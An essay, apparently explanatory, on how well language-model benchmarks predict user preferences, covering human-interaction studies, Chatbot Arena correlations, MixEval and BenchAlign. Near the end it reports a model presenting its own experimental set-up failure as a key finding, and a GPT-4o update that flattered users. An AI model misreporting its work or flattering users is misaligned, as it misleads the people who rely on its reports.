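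HellaSwag and TriviaQA don't test whether a model follows constraints such as a length limit. A user with room for two paragraphs may have no use for a five-paragraph story, even an excellent one. Such constraints are common in real requests, appearing in 26% of the customer and contractor prompts used to train the reward model.

The large drop in made-up information can explain only a small part of the 85% win rate, because just 11.8% of the test prompts were tasks that should stay within a given text. The same contractors also ranked the outputs and answered the yes-or-no questions about them. A contractor who liked a reply overall may have judged its details more generously, which would make these qualities look more important than they were.

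Qualities that benchmarks don't score can also favor the base model over the tuned one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that some customers found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the base models, which the company had not noticed when it ran the public benchmarks. The average customer still preferred InstructGPT, but a novelist looking for unusual ideas might reasonably have chosen GPT-3.

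### What happened when people worked with GPT-3-era models?

OpenAI's contractors read finished outputs and could not reply to the model. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) described this lack of interaction as the main gap in existing tests. They built a framework called HALIE and recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used a model for conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries or metaphors. They compared four models: Davinci, the large GPT-3 base model; TextDavinci, an instruction-tuned version of it; TextBabbage, a much smaller instruction-tuned model; and Jumbo, a large base model from AI21 Labs.

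In the quiz, 342 paid workers answered questions from a pool of 30 MMLU items. Each worker could ask one of the models for help on half of the questions. The model received only what the worker typed, so it got the question and its options only if the worker included them. In the crossword task, 350 workers spent about half an hour on a puzzle and could message a model for help. Workers in both tasks rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

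| Model | Quiz accuracy | Messages per question | Helpfulness, quiz | Crossword letters correct | Helpfulness, crossword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci (large, tuned) | **69%** | **1.78** | **4.60** | **63%** | **3.14** |
| TextBabbage (small, tuned) | 52% | 2.57 | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| Davinci (large, base) | 48% | 2.66 | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |
| Jumbo (large, base) | 54% | 2.32 | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |

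Workers did about as well in the quiz with the small tuned model as with the large base model. The four-point difference is within the margin of error. This fits OpenAI's result, though the quiz measured correct answers instead of opinions about a text.

In some subjects, the models ranked differently when workers used them than when the models answered alone. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four alone, but workers who used it tied for the best result. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet workers did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such cases were in the minority. Each subject had only six questions, so these reversals are suggestive at most.

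Workers adapted their prompts to the model they were using. One Davinci user found it better to type "cancer is caused by" than to ask what causes cancer, and a Jumbo user also got more from unfinished sentences than from questions. As the quiz went on, workers asked fewer plain questions with every model and included the answer options more often, especially with TextBabbage. People can therefore partly make up for a base model's weakness at following requests, but it takes effort. Davinci users needed about one and a half times as many messages per question as TextDavinci users.

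The crossword results give a reason not to treat preference as the better measure. Workers rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but they filled in significantly more correct letters with it on only one. On another puzzle, workers did worse with either tuned model. Workers using TextBabbage filled in the fewest correct letters of all, yet rated it above Davinci for both fluency and helpfulness. When asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage named the United States. Lee and colleagues suggest that users can mistake confident, fluent errors like this for help, in which case the score and the preference disagree because the user has misjudged the model.

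For the conversation task, 189 workers chatted with the models about everyday situations. They found TextDavinci the most sensible and the most human, but they judged 92% of Davinci's replies specific to what they had said, against 83% of TextDavinci's. All five replies sampled from TextDavinci to "I have a cat" were questions about the cat's name. Davinci's five were more varied, though one was the irrelevant "This sentence is false." Workers were equally inclined to keep talking to either model. The loss of variety resembles the complaint about creativity that OpenAI received, and none of the academic tests would have detected it.

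Outside judges can also rate models differently from users. In the summarisation task, people who had worked with the models gave different ratings from annotators who only read the results. OpenAI's win rates came from contractors, so users may have rated those models differently too.

### MMLU questions as conversations

HALIE's quiz was too small to support firm conclusions about single questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, repeated the idea on a larger scale with newer models. They compared GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model from 2024, with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller one from Meta, on 396 MMLU questions about mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. They used only questions that had passed the error check by Gema and colleagues and a second check of their own, so faulty questions should have little effect on the results.

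The main study had 650 paid workers. Each answered three questions alone and nine with one of the models, and received ten cents for every correct answer on top of a fixed payment. Some had to try each of the nine questions alone before using the model, while others could use it immediately. Workers had to send at least one message but could write whatever they liked. The main study and two pilot studies together produced 7,336 conversations.

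The researchers also tested the models without people, 50 times per question, in two main ways. In the usual format, the prompt includes five solved questions, and the model may reply only with a letter. In the free-text format, the model gets the question and its options without further instructions and can reply at any length. GPT-4o then extracts the answer.

When the model had to answer with a single letter, its scores differed from the accuracy of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference was 10 points with free-text answers. Much of the gap between this benchmark and real use therefore came from the single-letter format, which prevents a model from working through a mathematics problem.

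The remaining difference came from the people using the models. In free text, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question alone. Free-text scores were also a poor predictor of people's accuracy on individual questions. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas chance variation alone would have left it at 0.88 or more.

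Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning the worker entered nearly the original question and submitted the model's answer. The table includes what happened in the rest. In the table, "alone" means the free-text format.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people with the model did worse than the model alone | 57% | 39% |
| Questions on which they did better | 15% | 44% |
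| **Model always right alone, but the person answered wrongly:** | | |
| the model had given the right answer | 36% | 23% |
| the model had given no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| the model had given a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| **Model almost always wrong alone, but the person answered correctly:** | | |
| the model had given the right answer | 49% | 43% |

When people got a question wrong that the model could always solve alone, the model had usually never given them a correct answer; far less often, they had ignored one. In most of these conversations, the person had entered a related question instead of the original, often leaving out information needed to solve it. A benchmark prompt always contains the complete question, so the score doesn't measure whether a model notices missing information.

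People also made up for some of the weaker model's failures. They sometimes recognised its mistakes, and sometimes the way they phrased a question led it to an answer that it almost never reached on its own. Overall, the chatbots did more good than harm. Among workers who first tried a question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right with the model's help, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

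Chang and colleagues measured correct answers and did not ask which model people preferred. GPT-4o kept its overall lead, so the experiment shows that the gap between models can shrink when people use them, but not that it can reverse. The researchers gave the workers their questions, and people might describe their own questions more carefully. GPT-4o sorted the conversations into the categories above, which adds some error.

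Studies like this are expensive, so the team also trained GPT-4o to imitate the workers and had it chat with the two models about questions it had not seen. Before this training, its imitation made too few mistakes. Training raised the correlation between its accuracy and the real workers' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. But for Llama, the plain free-text test reached a correlation of 0.61 on the same questions.

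### A numerical model

A small calculation shows how a weaker model can win. Suppose that the value of a model's replies to a user is

value = A + w × F

A is the model's ability, as a benchmark with well-arranged prompts would measure it. F is how well the model follows plain requests, and w is how much F matters for the user's task. The chance that a user prefers model X to model Y is σ(value of X − value of Y), as in OpenAI's reward model. The numbers below are invented.

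| Model | A | F | Value, w = 0.5 | Value, w = 1 | Value, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| The same, with a few-shot text | 4 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Small tuned model | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Large tuned model | 3.5 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The benchmark ranks the large base model far above the small tuned one, by 4 to 2. A user with w = 2 sees values of 6 and 8 and prefers the small model in 88% of comparisons. With w = 0.5, the same user would prefer it in only 27%. The small model wins whenever

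w > (A of the large model − A of the small model) / (F of the small model − F of the large model)

Here the threshold is (4 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1. The few-shot text raises it to 1.33 and lowers the small model's win rate at w = 2 from 88% to 73%. The large tuned model has an alignment tax of half a point, yet users prefer it to the base model at all three values of w.

The causes above affect different parts of the formula. The kind of task affects w, which is low for an exam question with four options and high for a letter with precise instructions. A few-shot prompt affects F. First-token scoring causes errors in measuring A. Creativity and suitability for a customer assistant would need their own terms. If two models have the same F, the one with the higher A wins at every value of w.

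The formula is too simple in at least two ways. Ability can't fully make up for ignoring the request, because an excellent answer to a different question doesn't help the user. Multiplying A and F might therefore be more realistic than adding them. ChatBench also suggests that A should count for less when people can correct a model's errors or leave out half of the question.

### Whose weights?

The formula has no single correct w, since one user may need precise formatting and another only a fact. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) made a similar point about leaderboards in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, before InstructGPT existed. They borrow the term "utility" from economics, where it means the value a person gets from something. They argue that leaderboards have helped produce more accurate models at the expense of fairness, efficiency and robustness, because models are ranked on accuracy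 alone. A practitioner with modest hardware may get more value from a more efficient model that scores slightly lower.

They propose that leaderboards require other statistics of practical importance, which each user could weight according to need to calculate a personal ranking. In the invented example, a leaderboard would publish A and F separately, and the user would supply w. Chang and colleagues similarly note that people may sensibly choose a small model that runs on their own device over a much larger remote one if they do only slightly worse with it.

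A personal ranking can include only qualities that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, learned from customers already using InstructGPT that it lacked creativity.

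## When do scores predict which model people prefer?

The InstructGPT experiments compared models trained in very different ways. Later studies compared several sizes of one chat model, or many chat models from different developers. Most found that people prefer the models that score higher, even when the scores come from the old datasets.

### Four sizes of Llama 2

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They ran 160 tests on each of the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained all four on 2 trillion tokens and then tuned them with demonstrations and RLHF. Each MMLU subject counted as one test, and about a dozen of the datasets are from the GPT-3 suite.

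For the human scores, 2,104 paid annotators compared the Llama models' replies with those of an early version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's chat model. They judged 11,291 single replies and 2,081 longer conversations. Requests included how to make minestrone soup and how to reword "I need you to stop parking in my space" in a friendlier way. At least three people rated each pair from 1 to 7 by which side they preferred and how strongly. Averaging these ratings by type of request gave 55 human scores per model.

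Most tests correlated strongly with most human scores. HellaSwag, ARC, RACE, PIQA, Natural Questions and QuAC were among the best predictors, as were MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology. OpenBookQA and COPA correlated weakly or not at all.

Some kinds of request did not fit the pattern. On safety, and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, people gave lower scores to models with higher test scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules about safety and honesty more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor. Human scores for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to scores on most tests. The result for open question answering surprised the team because its tests cover that task, and it cites OpenBookQA as an example. But OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice science test and has little in common with a user's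 open question.

### How much can four models show?

The four models have the same developer and similar training, so they differ mainly in size. Any two measures that increase with size will therefore correlate across them. Size alone would probably have predicted people's preferences about as well as HellaSwag did.

With only four models, chance also produces high correlations. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings match exactly 1 time in 24. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their ordinary (Pearson) correlation is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so it exceeds 0.8 one time in ten. The study has 160 × 55 = 8,800 pairs of scores, so about 880 correlations would exceed 0.8 even if no pair were related.

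The study found mostly positive correlations, however, while unrelated scores would give as many negative ones as positive. All 8,800 pairs were computed from the same four models, so they are not the overwhelming evidence that independent pairs would be. If larger models do better on most tests and people also prefer their replies, that would be enough to produce thousands of positive correlations.

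The paper also reports that the table of correlations has only three nonzero singular values, which are numbers that show how many independent patterns a table contains. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of three underlying dimensions, one of them a dominant general ability. With four models, no other interpretation is needed:

1. Calculating a correlation begins with subtracting the mean from each set of four scores.
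2. The four differences add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.
3. Each test and each human score is therefore a point in a three-dimensional space, and a table of correlations between such points has at most three nonzero singular values.

Random numbers for four imaginary models would give the same count. The dominance of one value is informative, but it is also expected if model size drives most of the scores.

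Finally, the team tried to predict the human scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models, using about 150 test scores as inputs, and applied it to the fourth. Most predictions were close to the real scores. But with so many inputs and only three models, countless formulas fit perfectly, and the one usually chosen predicts a weighted mix of the three known human scores. A formula based only on the number of parameters might do as well, so the tests would have to predict better than that to be shown useful. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into their predictions because the sample is so small.

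The study still shows that scores and preferences can rise together after RLHF, at least among models with the same kind of post-training. It can't show that HellaSwag predicts preferences better than OpenBookQA, because OpenBookQA has only 500 items, which makes its scores noisier, and with only four models, one pair in the wrong order can greatly weaken the correlation.

### Votes on many models

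Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a request, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model rated d points above another has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead therefore means a 64% win rate. The Arena avoids the main weakness of the Llama 2 study because it covers many developers' models.

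*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) collected benchmark scores from public leaderboards and checked how closely each benchmark's ranking of models matched the Arena's on 1 May 2024. *Auto-Arena* (2024) did the same with nine models, and *Project MPG* (2024) with apparently twelve, a number inferred from its published significance values. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

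| Benchmark | Correlation with Arena ranking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.85 | *Project MPG* |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.78 | Ni and colleagues |
| ARC Easy | 0.58 | Ni and colleagues |
| MMLU | 0.56 | *Auto-Arena* |
| BoolQ | 0.37 | Ni and colleagues |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 0.37 | *Auto-Arena* |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.28 | Ni and colleagues |
| Average of the Open LLM Leaderboard | −0.15 | *Auto-Arena* |

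The two MMLU correlations, 0.56 and the leaderboard's −0.15, are very different but compatible. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.56 across nine models has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9. The −0.15 is just as uncertain.

In the larger collection, ten of 13 benchmarks on general subjects had correlations above 0.5, compared with one of eight on special fields such as programming. Ni and colleagues call the typical correlation limited. That is a fair description for someone choosing between two models, because a benchmark with a correlation of 0.5 ranks about a third of pairs in the wrong order.

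Tests in which a language model judges the replies match the Arena better. In the nine-model comparison, the correlation with the Arena was 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.86 for Arena-Hard. This is partly because these tests resemble the Arena. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) points out that they have a small number of questions on a wide range of subjects and compare replies, while older benchmarks have many questions on a narrow subject and an answer key. A judge model may also share users' bias toward a certain style, which would raise the correlation without making either judgement better.

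### Choosing old questions that resemble real ones

Ni and colleagues then tried to build a better predictor from existing benchmarks. They trained a model to find questions that people had asked on web pages, and matched each one with the most similar question from a pool of 18 benchmarks. The resulting benchmark, MixEval, has 4,000 questions with known answers, of which 51% come from TriviaQA, DROP and HellaSwag and 21% from MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo marks the written answers, so models lose less credit for unexpected wording than they would under exact match.

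MixEval's ranking of models correlated with the Arena's at 0.93, and MixEval-Hard, a harder selection of 1,000 questions, reached 0.96. Drawing the same number of questions from every benchmark worked much less well, as did picking questions at random in MixEval's proportions, so the choice of individual questions mattered. This is the best evidence that questions from the old datasets can predict preferences, even if the datasets' ordinary average scores do not.

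A correlation of 0.93 still leaves room for large errors between particular models. The following scores and ratings are from May 2024.

| Model | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.2 | 58.7 | 1258 |
| Yi-Large | 84.4 | 56.8 | 1239 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.0 | 55.9 | 1208 |
| Mistral Large | 84.2 | 50.3 | 1156 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 84.1 | 48.3 | 1147 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.7 | 42.8 | 1178 |
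| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7 | 43.0 | 1102 |

The top five models are within half a point of each other on MixEval, but their Arena ratings span 111 points, which corresponds to Gemini beating Qwen 65% of the time. MixEval-Hard ranks the five in the same order as the Arena. A random ordering of five models would match only once in 120 times, though a table of 44 models contains many groups of five that could have been picked. Most likely, the models differed in ability and MixEval was too easy to show it.

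Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo are level on both tests, so harder questions do not help predict which one users prefer. The ratings imply that users would choose Haiku 61% of the time, and something that neither test measures must account for most of that preference.

### Changing the weight of each question

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, kept the questions and changed how much each one counts. Their method, BenchAlign, gives model i the score

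sᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₘxᵢₘ

where xᵢ₁ is the model's result on question 1 and w₁ is that question's weight. An ordinary benchmark gives every question the same weight. BenchAlign learns the weights from pairs of models in which one is known to be preferred. It minimises the same loss as OpenAI's reward model did, with the scores of two whole models in place of the rewards for two replies.

The data come from Hugging Face's second leaderboard, which had results for more than 4,000 models on 21,065 usable questions. None of its tests is from the GPT-3 suite. The team learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. The table shows how well three ways of scoring ranked these larger models.

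| Simulated preference (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | **0.71** |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | **0.33** |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | **0.71** |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | **0.66** |

An equally weighted average of the five benchmarks barely predicted which large model the reward models would favour, but the same answers, combined using learned weights, predicted it fairly well in three of the four cases.

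Reward models, rather than people, scored these models' replies to 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The honesty data behind some of those reward models consist of judgements by GPT-4. The result was much weaker with the GPT2 reward model, so the outcome depends heavily on which reward model is used. The learned weight on a question can also be negative, which means a wrong answer raises a model's score, so the new score may predict preferences well but no longer measures ability.

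The method also needs a trustworthy preference ranking to learn from, and Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has one may not need a new benchmark. Without special selection, learning the weights required about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Twenty well-chosen models would have been enough in most cases, but the team found no way to pick them in advance.

### Benchmark scores and real work

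Benchmark averages can also overstate how useful current models are at work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A model's score is the share of those standards that its work meets. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which nearly tied on the index, both averaged 65%. But they write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

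*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that scored highest on the index. None met the employee standard.

Benchmark scores may improve faster than models' ability to do useful work, because designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong and colleagues add that designers often calibrate a benchmark to separate new models from old ones, without considering how well a person would do. On Epoch's tasks, models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at tasks that required judgement.

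These grades show that a model can lead a benchmark index and still fall short of what an employer expects of its staff. They come from a few kinds of task at one research group, and another employer's tasks might give different results. They also aren't votes, so they don't show which model people like.

### General ability and later training

The findings fit together if a user's preference depends on A + T. As in the earlier formula, A is the ability that the benchmark measures, while T covers everything else that users value. If A and T are unrelated across a group of models, the correlation between benchmark scores and preferences is

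ρ = SD(A) / √(SD(A)² + SD(T)²)

SD is the standard deviation, or how much the models differ. Suppose that SD(T) is 1:

| Differences in ability, SD(A) | Correlation between scores and preferences |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 |

The test is equally good in all three rows, and users have the same tastes. Only the choice of models differs.

Llama 2's four sizes received similar later training, so T hardly varied and the correlations were high. The Arena models in Ni and colleagues' study range from small open models to GPT-4o, so A varied widely. Hugging Face's leaderboard is closer to the bottom row because many of its entries are modified versions of the same few base models. This may be why equal weights predicted so little there, although a poor match between the tests and the IFEval prompts would have the same effect.

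The correlation can even become negative if training raises T while lowering A, as RLHF without extra web text did to the largest GPT-3. Often, the scores barely change instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) observes that users strongly prefer tuned chat models to their base models, although the two score about the same on MMLU and HELM.

This seems to conflict with a suggestion by Ni and colleagues that abilities from pretraining may affect people's preferences more than later training does. They found that base models' MixEval scores, obtained with five solved examples in the prompt, correlated at 0.95 with those of their chat versions. The correlation shows that tuning mostly preserves the order of models on MixEval. It can't show how much tuning adds to the models' appeal to users, because no user voted on the base models.

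The Arena data also indicate roughly how large a score gap must be to predict which model users prefer. From the lowest-rated model to the highest, MixEval scores rise by 44 points and ratings by 360, or about 8 rating points per point of score. A ten-point lead on MixEval therefore suggests a win rate of only about 62%. Among models with nearly equal scores, ratings differed by up to 111 points, which is more than the roughly 80 points that a ten-point lead predicts. A much higher score on a broad test is a reason to expect users to prefer a model, but a lead of two or three points is very weak evidence.

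This account is an interpretation. Testing it would require many independent models in which ability and later training vary separately, and none of these studies has that design.

### How good is the yardstick?

All these correlations are measured against people's choices, or a simulation of them, as the correct answer. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) also uses the Arena as its standard, but warns that the site is not a true gold standard because its data collection is opaque and may be biased.

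Length is one source of bias. Longer summaries won more often in OpenAI's work with Reddit posts, and voters in the Arena may likewise favour long replies with headings and lists. The site therefore also offers a ranking that adjusts for such features, and the same 2025 paper uses that ranking to order its models. The adjustment may not be right in every case, because a longer reply may contain more of what the user needs.

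Users may also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users and praised them so much that many rejected it and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Its trials with a small group of users had favoured the update, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

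Developers can also raise a rating by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in the Arena before it released Llama 4, and that some developers could choose which results to publish. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, part of the top variant's lead is genuine, but readers can't tell how much from the published rating.

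A single ranking also hides differences between users. Ni and colleagues found that requests from the Arena were more technical than questions from the web or conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They also found that MixEval-Hard matched the Arena's overall ranking slightly better than the Arena's own ranking for English requests did.

The mix of voters can change which model ranks higher, even when the models and each group's preferences stay the same. In an invented example, programmers prefer model X to model Y in 70% of comparisons, and everyone else prefers X in only 10%. If programmers cast 60% of the votes, X wins 46% of the time and ranks below Y. If they cast 75%, X wins 55% of the time and ranks above Y.

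### Should preference be the standard?

Unlike an answer key, preference judgments don't require anyone to decide beforehand what makes a reply good. Contractors noticed that InstructGPT did what customers asked, which the academic datasets did not score. People can also vote on stories, advice and other tasks without a single right answer. The Arena's users keep bringing new requests, so developers cannot simply train on a fixed set of questions. If the purpose of a chatbot is to serve its users, their opinion is direct evidence of how well it does so.

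The argument is weakest where users cannot judge what they read. In the crossword experiment described earlier, people rated a small tuned model as more helpful than a large base model, even though they filled in fewer correct letters with the tuned model. In a more recent case from Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and gave them too few tokens to return an answer in 22% of the runs. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. Someone comparing two such reports for a minute would probably vote for the one that reads better, and only a reader who checked the set-up would find the mistake.

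A user who wants help with something harmful may well prefer the model that provides it. This is one reason OpenAI told its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks. The contractors' rankings were therefore a compromise between what people like and what the company thought they should get.

How good a birthday poem is depends almost entirely on the recipient's taste, which a benchmark can only approximate. Benchmarks are a better measure than votes for tasks like tax calculations, where the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Much everyday use falls between the two. A letter to a landlord, for example, needs the right tone, which the sender can judge, but it also has to state the law correctly, which the sender often can't judge.
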